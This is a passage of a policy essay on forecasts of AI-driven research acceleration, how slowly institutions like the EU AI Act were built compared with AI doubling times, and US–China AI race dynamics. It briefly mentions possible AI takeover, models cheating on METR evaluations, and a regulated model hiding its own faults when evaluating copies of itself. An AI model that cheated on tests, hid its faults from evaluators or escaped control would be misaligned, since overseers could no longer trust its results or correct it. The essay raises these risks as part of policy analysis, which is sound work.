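The three paths are fairly close for the first few months, but a second year on the bottom one would bring about 40 years' worth of progress. Two estimates aren't enough to show which path AI is on, and both are uncertain. METR's range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3, is wide enough to fit all three.

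The starting point may also be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its R&D compute than its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to avoid going back from frontier AI to GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies an uplift of about 1.3. This leaves out some of the benefit because it compares frontier AI with an older model rather than with no AI, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 1.3 and 7.

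### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Even if AI soon does most AI research, it might not quickly become good at everything else. Lifland and colleagues separate two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. Tadepalli accepts that METR's report is relevant to the first milestone but denies that it is evidence about how soon the second would follow, because progress in other fields may need data that AI companies have to collect from the outside world.

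The case for expecting rapid progress on the first milestone rests partly on what AI has done in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test. In Patel's view, AI can do this kind of research by persistently combining and trying known ideas, much as it has done with open mathematics problems, without needing profound new theories. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its central idea, attention, was already known before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

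This argument works better for small experiments than for AI research as a whole. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides research judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large training run, which gives clear feedback. The other is judging whether the measured improvement makes the model more useful, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the projected date for top-expert-dominating AI is June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5, the date moves to February 2029.

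That single assumption accounts for 20 months, and there is little evidence on which value is right. The slower value seems more plausible for now. Models still do worse at work that needs judgement than at work a computer can grade, and Naam found much shorter time horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters surveyed in 2025 thought a large acceleration before 2029 was unlikely. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on general questions, how likely it was that two years of AI progress before 2029 would match the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. With only 18 participants, the survey is mainly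 useful as a baseline.

METR's Anthropic report then changed some forecasts abruptly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance.

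| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | Research skill keeps improving at its recent pace and carries over to other fields |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Automated research then accelerates and overcomes AI's remaining weaknesses |
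| Paul Christiano | Very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | AI gains power before developers can reliably control it |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI research is as easy to check as mathematics |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher somewhat less than 50% likely in 2027 | Small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot |
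| Tadepalli | Superintelligence unlikely in 2027 | R&D compute explains much of the speed-up, and other fields may need new data |
| Ege Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Software can't improve itself very far on fixed resources |

These forecasts refer to different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's forecast, which is about humans losing control. That depends on the security and goals of AI systems as well as their abilities, and Christiano wants developers to pause until security and goals are in much better shape. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

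The AI Futures Project used several methods, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them gives July or September 2027 without assuming any further acceleration, so these early dates don't depend on compounding. They depend more on the view that AI is already close to automating AI research. Several of the methods rely on data from one company, including METR's estimate, staff polls and Anthropic's chart of how much research AI does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When the group also required its main model to match the 1.2-fold speed-up for May, the predicted dates moved later.

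Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the feedback loop. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil defines a software-only singularity as a loop in which AI keeps finding far more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements and might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In the simple model's terms, Kokotajlo expects *r* to stay above the threshold for a long time, while Erdil expects the loop to run out of chips, data or easy discoveries first.

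Davidson is between the two, seeing METR's report as real but not overwhelming evidence that progress will keep accelerating once AI research is fully automated. In the first version, Davidson expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway loop. Progress could therefore become much faster without an explosion, and the evidence for that is considerably stronger than the evidence for an explosion.

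## How much time does each pace leave for building institutions?

At its pace since 2019, AI would take about two years to progress from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take a working month. At its recent pace, it would take just over one year. Governments have rarely built institutions that fast. The EU needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than eleven years from first proposal to entry into force.

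### From doubling times to dates

A working month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours, so reaching it takes about 3.4 doublings. The wait is the number of doublings times the doubling time. METR puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and a little over four since 2023. The last column below assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, with the first doubling taking four months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before.

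| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, with a shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 | 13.5 | 12 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 72 | 41 | 26 |
| Forty-year career | 12.3 | 86 | 49 | 29 |

The dates in the slowest and fastest columns are a year apart for a working month and almost five years apart for a whole career. The two faster columns differ by six weeks in the top row, too little for anyone to notice in time to change a plan, but by 20 months in the bottom row. The shrinking series would fit infinitely many doublings into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. No real trend can do that, so the lower rows mainly show how much a distant date depends on the assumed pace.

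METR's estimate of 16 hours or more was for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Counting from then, AI would reach tasks of a working month in April 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in late May 2027 at four. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. A working month is two doublings from 40 hours, so counting from November 2026, AI would reach it in early 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in July 2027 at four.

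These dates could easily be wrong by several months. According to ErnestScribbler, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move every date by about eight months at the slower pace and five at the faster one. Counting the failed human attempts that METR leaves out would raise the horizons by 28–47% and make the dates one to four months earlier. The conversion also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last, which Fithian could check only on tasks of up to 30 hours.

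Even well-informed forecasts for a single year have gone out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours, with equal chances of it being shorter or longer. Seven weeks later, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative.

A legislator may care more about ordinary work than about METR's tasks, and the dates for ordinary work are later. Naam's comparison put time horizons on benchmarks at 33 times those on OpenAI's real research tasks, a gap of about five doublings. If that ratio stayed constant, AI would handle real tasks of a given length about 20 months after benchmark tasks of that length at the faster pace, and about 35 months after at the slower one. If the gap is growing, the delay will be longer.

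### How long institutions have taken

The AI Act dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For the AI cases, the last column gives METR's 50% horizon for the best measured model at the start and end. All these horizons come from METR's original task suite, and *AI Doubling Rate* lists the earlier ones by release date.

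| Institution | Main stages | Time to working rules | Frontier meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal April 2021; deal December 2023; in force August 2024; rules for general-purpose models August 2025; postponed high-risk rules December 2027 and August 2028 | 4 years 3 months for general-purpose models; 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months for high-risk systems | 9 seconds to 109 minutes by August 2025 |
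| UK AI Security Institute | Task force April 2023; institute November 2023; first published test results May 2024 | 13 months | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | First bill February 2024, veto September 2024; new bill January 2025, signature September 2025, in force January 2026 | 1 year, or 1 year 11 months from the first bill | 8.5 minutes to at least 4.8 hours, from the first bill |
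| International Atomic Energy Agency | US proposal December 1953; statute October 1956; agency July 1957; first inspection rules January 1961 | About 7 years | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal 1958; UN resolution December 1961; open for signature July 1968; in force March 1970 | Over 11 years | |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Scientific warning June 1974; UN talks January 1982; framework convention March 1985; protocol September 1987; in force January 1989 | 7 years from the start of talks | |

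The time horizon doubled more than nine times between the European Commission's proposal and when the rules for general-purpose models took effect. Regulators could not enforce those rules for another year, and by then Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Britain was much quicker, partly because its institute began as a task force inside an existing ministry and had no power to compel companies to do anything. Britain was also lucky that the frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so the horizon didn't double while the institute was getting started. At four months per doubling, the horizon would double three times in the same 13 months.

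California's law is perhaps the most encouraging case, because it is binding and the successful bill took only a year. But that bill drew on a long fight over an earlier bill that was vetoed, and it is much less demanding. It mostly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, whereas the vetoed bill would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms.

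### What takes the time

Reaching agreement is usually the slowest part of building an institution. According to the Council of the EU, member states took 20 months to agree on their own position on the AI Act, then another year to reach a deal with the European Parliament. Final drafting, translation and the formal votes took another eight months. Talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty stalled for years because the Soviet Union objected to American plans for a nuclear force shared among NATO members.

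Passing a law may take less than half the time needed to put it into effect. The AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed, and its first high-risk rules will apply 40 months after that. The EU postponed these rules by 16 months from the original date of August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason was to first give companies the technical standards and guidelines that turn general legal duties into concrete procedures. Over those 16 months, the length of tasks AI can handle could grow 16-fold if it doubles every four months, or about fivefold if it doubles every seven.

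Someone also has to enforce the rules. The European Commission's list of what had to be in place by August 2025 includes a national authority in every member state, national laws on penalties, an AI Board and a scientific panel. These bodies need people who understand frontier models, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

Even METR, which does little besides evaluating AI, typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had no estimate for. A regulator that needed a legally defensible result would probably take longer.

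AI has the fewest precedents for verification, the step of checking that others comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency took three and a half years after its founding to agree on its first inspection rules, even though it was tracking a physical material. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. Large training runs do need many advanced chips, which inspectors could count, but a count wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

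### What a crisis can speed up

A crisis can greatly shorten negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they agreed on the text of a partial ban in under two weeks of talks in July 1963, and it took effect that October.

They managed this by leaving verification out of the treaty, which covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, where countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. A treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996 and still isn't in force.

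Inspection systems have been slow to build, even after a scare made it obvious that the old one had failed. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency took until 1997 to approve stronger inspection rules, which applied only in countries that accepted them.

The Montreal Protocol was quicker partly because it did not need a staff of inspectors. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986, and governments had a text nine months later. The protocol covered a few chemicals from a small number of manufacturers, and countries could report their own production and trade. Governments had also been negotiating for years before the hole was reported, and had a framework convention to build on.

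A deadline, like a small crisis, can make lawmakers act quickly. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act that were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. So the EU could finish a law in eight months, at least when that law mostly gave people more time, which is much easier to agree on than a new duty.

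These cases suggest preparing the slow parts of an institution before a crisis. A government can draft rules, train inspectors and test ways of checking compliance before there is political will to use them. None of this can be done in the two weeks when leaders are suddenly willing to sign an agreement.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that makes preparation difficult. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive and slow.

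The AI Act ran into the first half of this dilemma. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models because it sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and could do many of those tasks without having been built for any of them. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

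Acceleration shortens the time between knowing enough to regulate AI and losing the chance to. Suppose AI's main effects become clear when it can do week-long tasks (40 hours), and society can no longer easily change course once it can do year-long ones (2,000 hours). Getting from one to the other takes 5.6 doublings. That is 39 months if each doubling takes seven months, 23 months if each takes four, and 18 months with the shrinking doubling time. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, so a law that took as long would be in time at the seven-month pace but more than a year late at the other two.

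The example assumes that capability sets both the start and the end of the interval, but adoption may set the end. If society becomes dependent on AI only as fast as firms reorganise around it, faster progress would bring the evidence forward without moving the end much, leaving more time to act. However, studying a model's effects takes calendar time, and findings about last year's models are less useful when this year's are very different. Whether acceleration shortens the interval therefore depends largely on whether capability or adoption causes the harm.

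### Does adoption set the deadline?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the time available depends mostly on how fast people adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades, as they did with electricity. A company that buys an AI system still has to change its workflows, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. On this view, governments have time for normal lawmaking, and faster improvement in AI capabilities doesn't shorten that time much.

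Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that the main disagreement about AI risk is now how quickly very capable AI would change the world. Many people who aren't worried also expect such AI soon, but they expect its effects to be slow. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI able to do all scientists' intellectual work would compress centuries of technological progress into a few years or less. If so, even an extra year or two to adjust would be very valuable.

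The adoption argument is convincing for effects that depend on adoption, such as job losses or changes in how courts and schools work. It fits the productivity figures, which have yet to show any acceleration. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. To deal with misuse, they propose resilience, or strengthening defences across society, for example by finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that this also requires governments to act, and that veto points accumulated over decades have slowed policymaking in the United States.

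Other dangers could arise inside a laboratory before any customer has used the model. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, think AI companies are not on track to give it the goals they intend. If a company then used such a system to design its successors, the harm could begin without any adoption. A thief could also steal an unreleased model. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the industry to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards.

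If that forecast is right, most of the institutions in the table would take too long to build. If governments began work in January 2027, a body like the British institute could open by August, and a law like California's could be in force by January 2028. A law that took as long as the AI Act would enter into force in spring 2030.

The forecast may well be too early, given how much forecasters disagree. But even with a later date, adoption wouldn't be a useful guide to this kind of danger, which would still come before release. Narayanan accepts part of this point. In a September 2026 comment on Anthropic's data, Narayanan predicted that people would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task that anyone could clearly specify, because much of a job is hard-to-define work between those tasks. Narayanan considers this bottleneck essential for human control and thinks a fully closed loop,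 in which AI improves AI without people, could remove it. Narayanan therefore sees such a loop as a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

So different rules have different deadlines. Rules about employment can come after AI is adopted, while rules about misuse have to be ready around the time a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Rules about research inside AI companies have to come before the research, which is the area existing law covers least. The AI Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the market, although California requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

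### Could AI speed up the institutions?

AI can already help with much of the paperwork by comparing and translating drafts, summarising thousands of public comments and looking for contradictions with existing law. If it had eliminated the AI Act's final eight months of drafting, translation and voting, the law would have entered into force after 31 months instead of 39. Governments and parliamentarians spent most of those 31 months working out what they could accept, and faster drafting would not have changed what the governments wanted.

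AI could save more time after a law passes. Missing technical standards helped delay the high-risk rules, and writing standards involves a lot of research and drafting that AI could help with. AI could also help test models. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating in its test runs, though people still review the flagged runs. For now, AI is less useful for deciding what to test, because models did poorly at designing evaluations for METR.

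A regulator that relies on AI also needs a way to check the AI's work. The most capable models come from the companies being regulated, and a model that hides its own faults would be unreliable for evaluating copies of itself. Lobbyists can also use AI to produce more objections and amendments for officials to answer. AI is therefore most likely to save time on work that officials can check easily, such as translation, and least likely to speed up the bargaining that took most of the time in Brussels.

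## How does faster progress affect an AI arms race?

Faster progress probably makes an AI arms race harder to stop, because a lead of a few months matters more and rivals have less time to check each other's promises. It could also help stop the race if it frightens both sides into talks. An arms race here is a contest in which rivals each speed up, or accept more risk, because they expect the others to. The United States and China show several signs of being in one, although their governments are still negotiating.

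### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

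A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, don't know their own capability or each other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time. Its expected payoff rises to 0.54, and its rival's falls to about 0.4.

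The rival has the same temptation, so both teams keep cutting safety until each reaches 0.5. At that point, cutting another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, but a win is now worth only 0.5, so the cut would add 0.005 to the team's expected payoff. It would also make a disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which would subtract 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the teams stop there, with a 50% risk of disaster. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what full safety would have given both, and neither is more likely to win than before.

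The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two, with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

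Adding teams to the race usually makes a disaster more likely, while less enmity between them makes it less likely. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because winning then depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. If every capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because if it took more precautions, its rival could overtake it by taking none.

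However, the teams in this model choose only once and can't make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Both results are plausible, because knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners, but a team that can't see its rival's capabilities can't tell whether the rival is keeping a promise.

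### What changes when progress speeds up

The model of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include time, so it can't directly show how the pace of progress affects a race. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate the effect roughly. The table uses Epoch AI's rates of progress for non-reasoning and reasoning models, and the last column shows the result if the pace doubles again.

| | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
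|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a six-month lead | 3 points | 7 points | 14 points |
| Gain from three months of undetected cheating | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| Time for a rival to close an 8-point gap if the leader pauses | 16 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |

At the fastest pace of progress, a country six months behind faces a capability gap twice as large as it would at today's pace. Falling behind is therefore worse, which has the same effect as higher enmity in the race model.

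This assumes that the lag stays the same in months, which is likely if followers mostly copy the leader and copying takes a fixed time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain less than 5 points in four months, so the larger gap probably reflects how fast it moved early in the year.

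Faster progress also makes promises harder to check. Suppose two countries agree to pause, and inspectors need three months to discover a secret training programme. If the pace of progress doubles, a country that cheats gains twice as much before anyone notices, so inspectors would have to discover the programme in half the time to keep the incentive to cheat the same. The formal model of AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities.

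Faster progress gives a leader less time to pause for safety work, unless its lead in points has grown too. A leader that is 8 points ahead could pause for seven months at today's pace before a rival caught up, but for only half as long if the pace doubled.

Faster progress also makes agreements go out of date sooner. A treaty might cap training compute at the level needed for some dangerous ability. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the cap would have to fall 36-fold in two years to keep blocking that ability. If methods improved twice as fast, it would have to fall about 1,300-fold. Negotiators who had spent years agreeing on the first cap would have to renegotiate it almost immediately.

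### How speed could help

Fast progress can also make the danger obvious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. If acceleration convinced both sides that the winner would probably suffer too, each would have a selfish reason to stop. Roussel (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

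This only works if both sides believe in the danger at about the same time. If the side that is ahead trusts its own precautions, it may see acceleration as a reason to continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

Slow progress also has a drawback, because it gives more competitors time to join. Suppose a pause holds back only the largest training runs, while methods keep getting six times as efficient each year. A model that cost $600 million to train would cost $100 million a year later and about $17 million the year after that. Many more companies could then reach the frontier, and an agreement would have to include all of them. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) already counts dozens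 of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders.

Faster progress seems more likely to worsen than ease a race between rivals who distrust each other. The harmful effects follow from simple arithmetic, while the helpful one depends on both governments drawing the same conclusion from uncertain evidence.

### When a race becomes entrenched

A race is entrenched when it would continue even if the original reason for it disappeared. Nobody can observe this directly, but outsiders can see some signs of it.

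Companies and governments that fear a rival hide their methods and their best models, and this secrecy means that neither side can easily prove later that it has stopped racing. Opening one laboratory to inspectors doesn't help much if there might be another hidden one.

Military programmes are hard to reverse because armed forces design their plans and equipment around a new technology. Giving it up would weaken the country's defences until something replaced it. A rival also can't be sure whether a system that finds software flaws is meant for defence or attack.

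Heavy investment can also make an AI race harder to slow down. Once a company has paid for a data centre, it can't get that money back, so it has reason to keep the centre running as long as revenue exceeds operating costs. It may therefore continue a project that it would never start today. Investment also creates interest groups, such as chip suppliers, shareholders and regions with new jobs. Each would lose a lot from a slowdown, while the benefits of a safer world are spread over everyone, so these groups tend to lobby harder than those who would gain from slowing down.

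The clearest sign of an arms race is a policy that officials justify by citing a rival's progress. The rival can then cite that policy to justify its own response, and an official who wants to repeal the policy has to argue in public that the threat was exaggerated.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and punishments were in place, and no country could veto the punishments. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls later.

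The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Talks continued without success until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech. In July, the CIA had still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

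The American and Soviet positions hardly moved in three years of diplomacy. The United States wanted to keep its lead until it could trust the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union refused to be held in second place. More time would probably not have resolved this disagreement. China might object in the same way to an AI agreement that preserved today's gap with the United States.

Speed did matter in two other ways. American officials had little reason to compromise in 1948 because they expected their atomic monopoly to last until 1953. And once the Soviet Union also had the bomb, it was too late to prevent national arsenals, so later negotiators had to settle for limiting them.

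### The missile gap

The second case began when the United States overestimated how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

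By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence estimated that the country had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Historians usually put the true number at four. The 1958 estimate had described what Soviet industry could build, but many politicians treated it as a forecast.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that the gap didn't exist. The United States expanded its missile programmes anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force in turn and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information, his country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

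Better information would have calmed this race, because the United States was far ahead in 1961 and a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without falling behind. This is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which public knowledge is most dangerous when the rivals are close.

Similar mistakes are possible with AI. For example, METR's alternative estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9. A Chinese planner who assumed 2.9 would see a much more threatening rival than one who assumed 1.1, and neither could check whether the assumption was right.

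### How far behind is China?

The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

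Some commentators think China has closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had "all but erased" the American lead. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up.

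Tests of hacking ability gave a different result within days. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best models could take full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A government worried about an arms race should probably give more weight to these results than to results in front-end coding.

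The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the US and China at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. Percentages are the least helpful way to describe this gap, because even a small one can represent many months of progress, especially on a test where the best models score close to the maximum.

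The gap may be widening again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American restrictions.

### Chips and copied outputs

Those restrictions show how one side's policy can provoke the next. The United States limits which AI chips China can buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip available to China under licence.

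Chinese developers have made up for some of the missing computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

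In mid-November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again, this time to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, American export controls will become much less effective, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is many years behind.

Outsiders don't know how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the size of China's lag depends on access to American models, and Chinese developers might struggle to take the lead through distillation.

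The borrowing also goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. Rivals in a pure arms race would avoid depending on each other like this.

### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in December. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September meeting set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the White House didn't say what counts as an incident.

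According to Bessent, the presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be useful if both armed forces kept to it, but it's hard to see how either could check whether the other was doing so, because software that recommends a target looks much like software that selects one.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and the American government doesn't want such a limit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the November meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

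Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were on friendly terms but had not resolved their disputes over chips. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, suggested that the two sides might start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. That is sensible, but at a doubling time of four months, AI time horizons would grow eightfold during a year spent building trust.

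### Is the race already entrenched?

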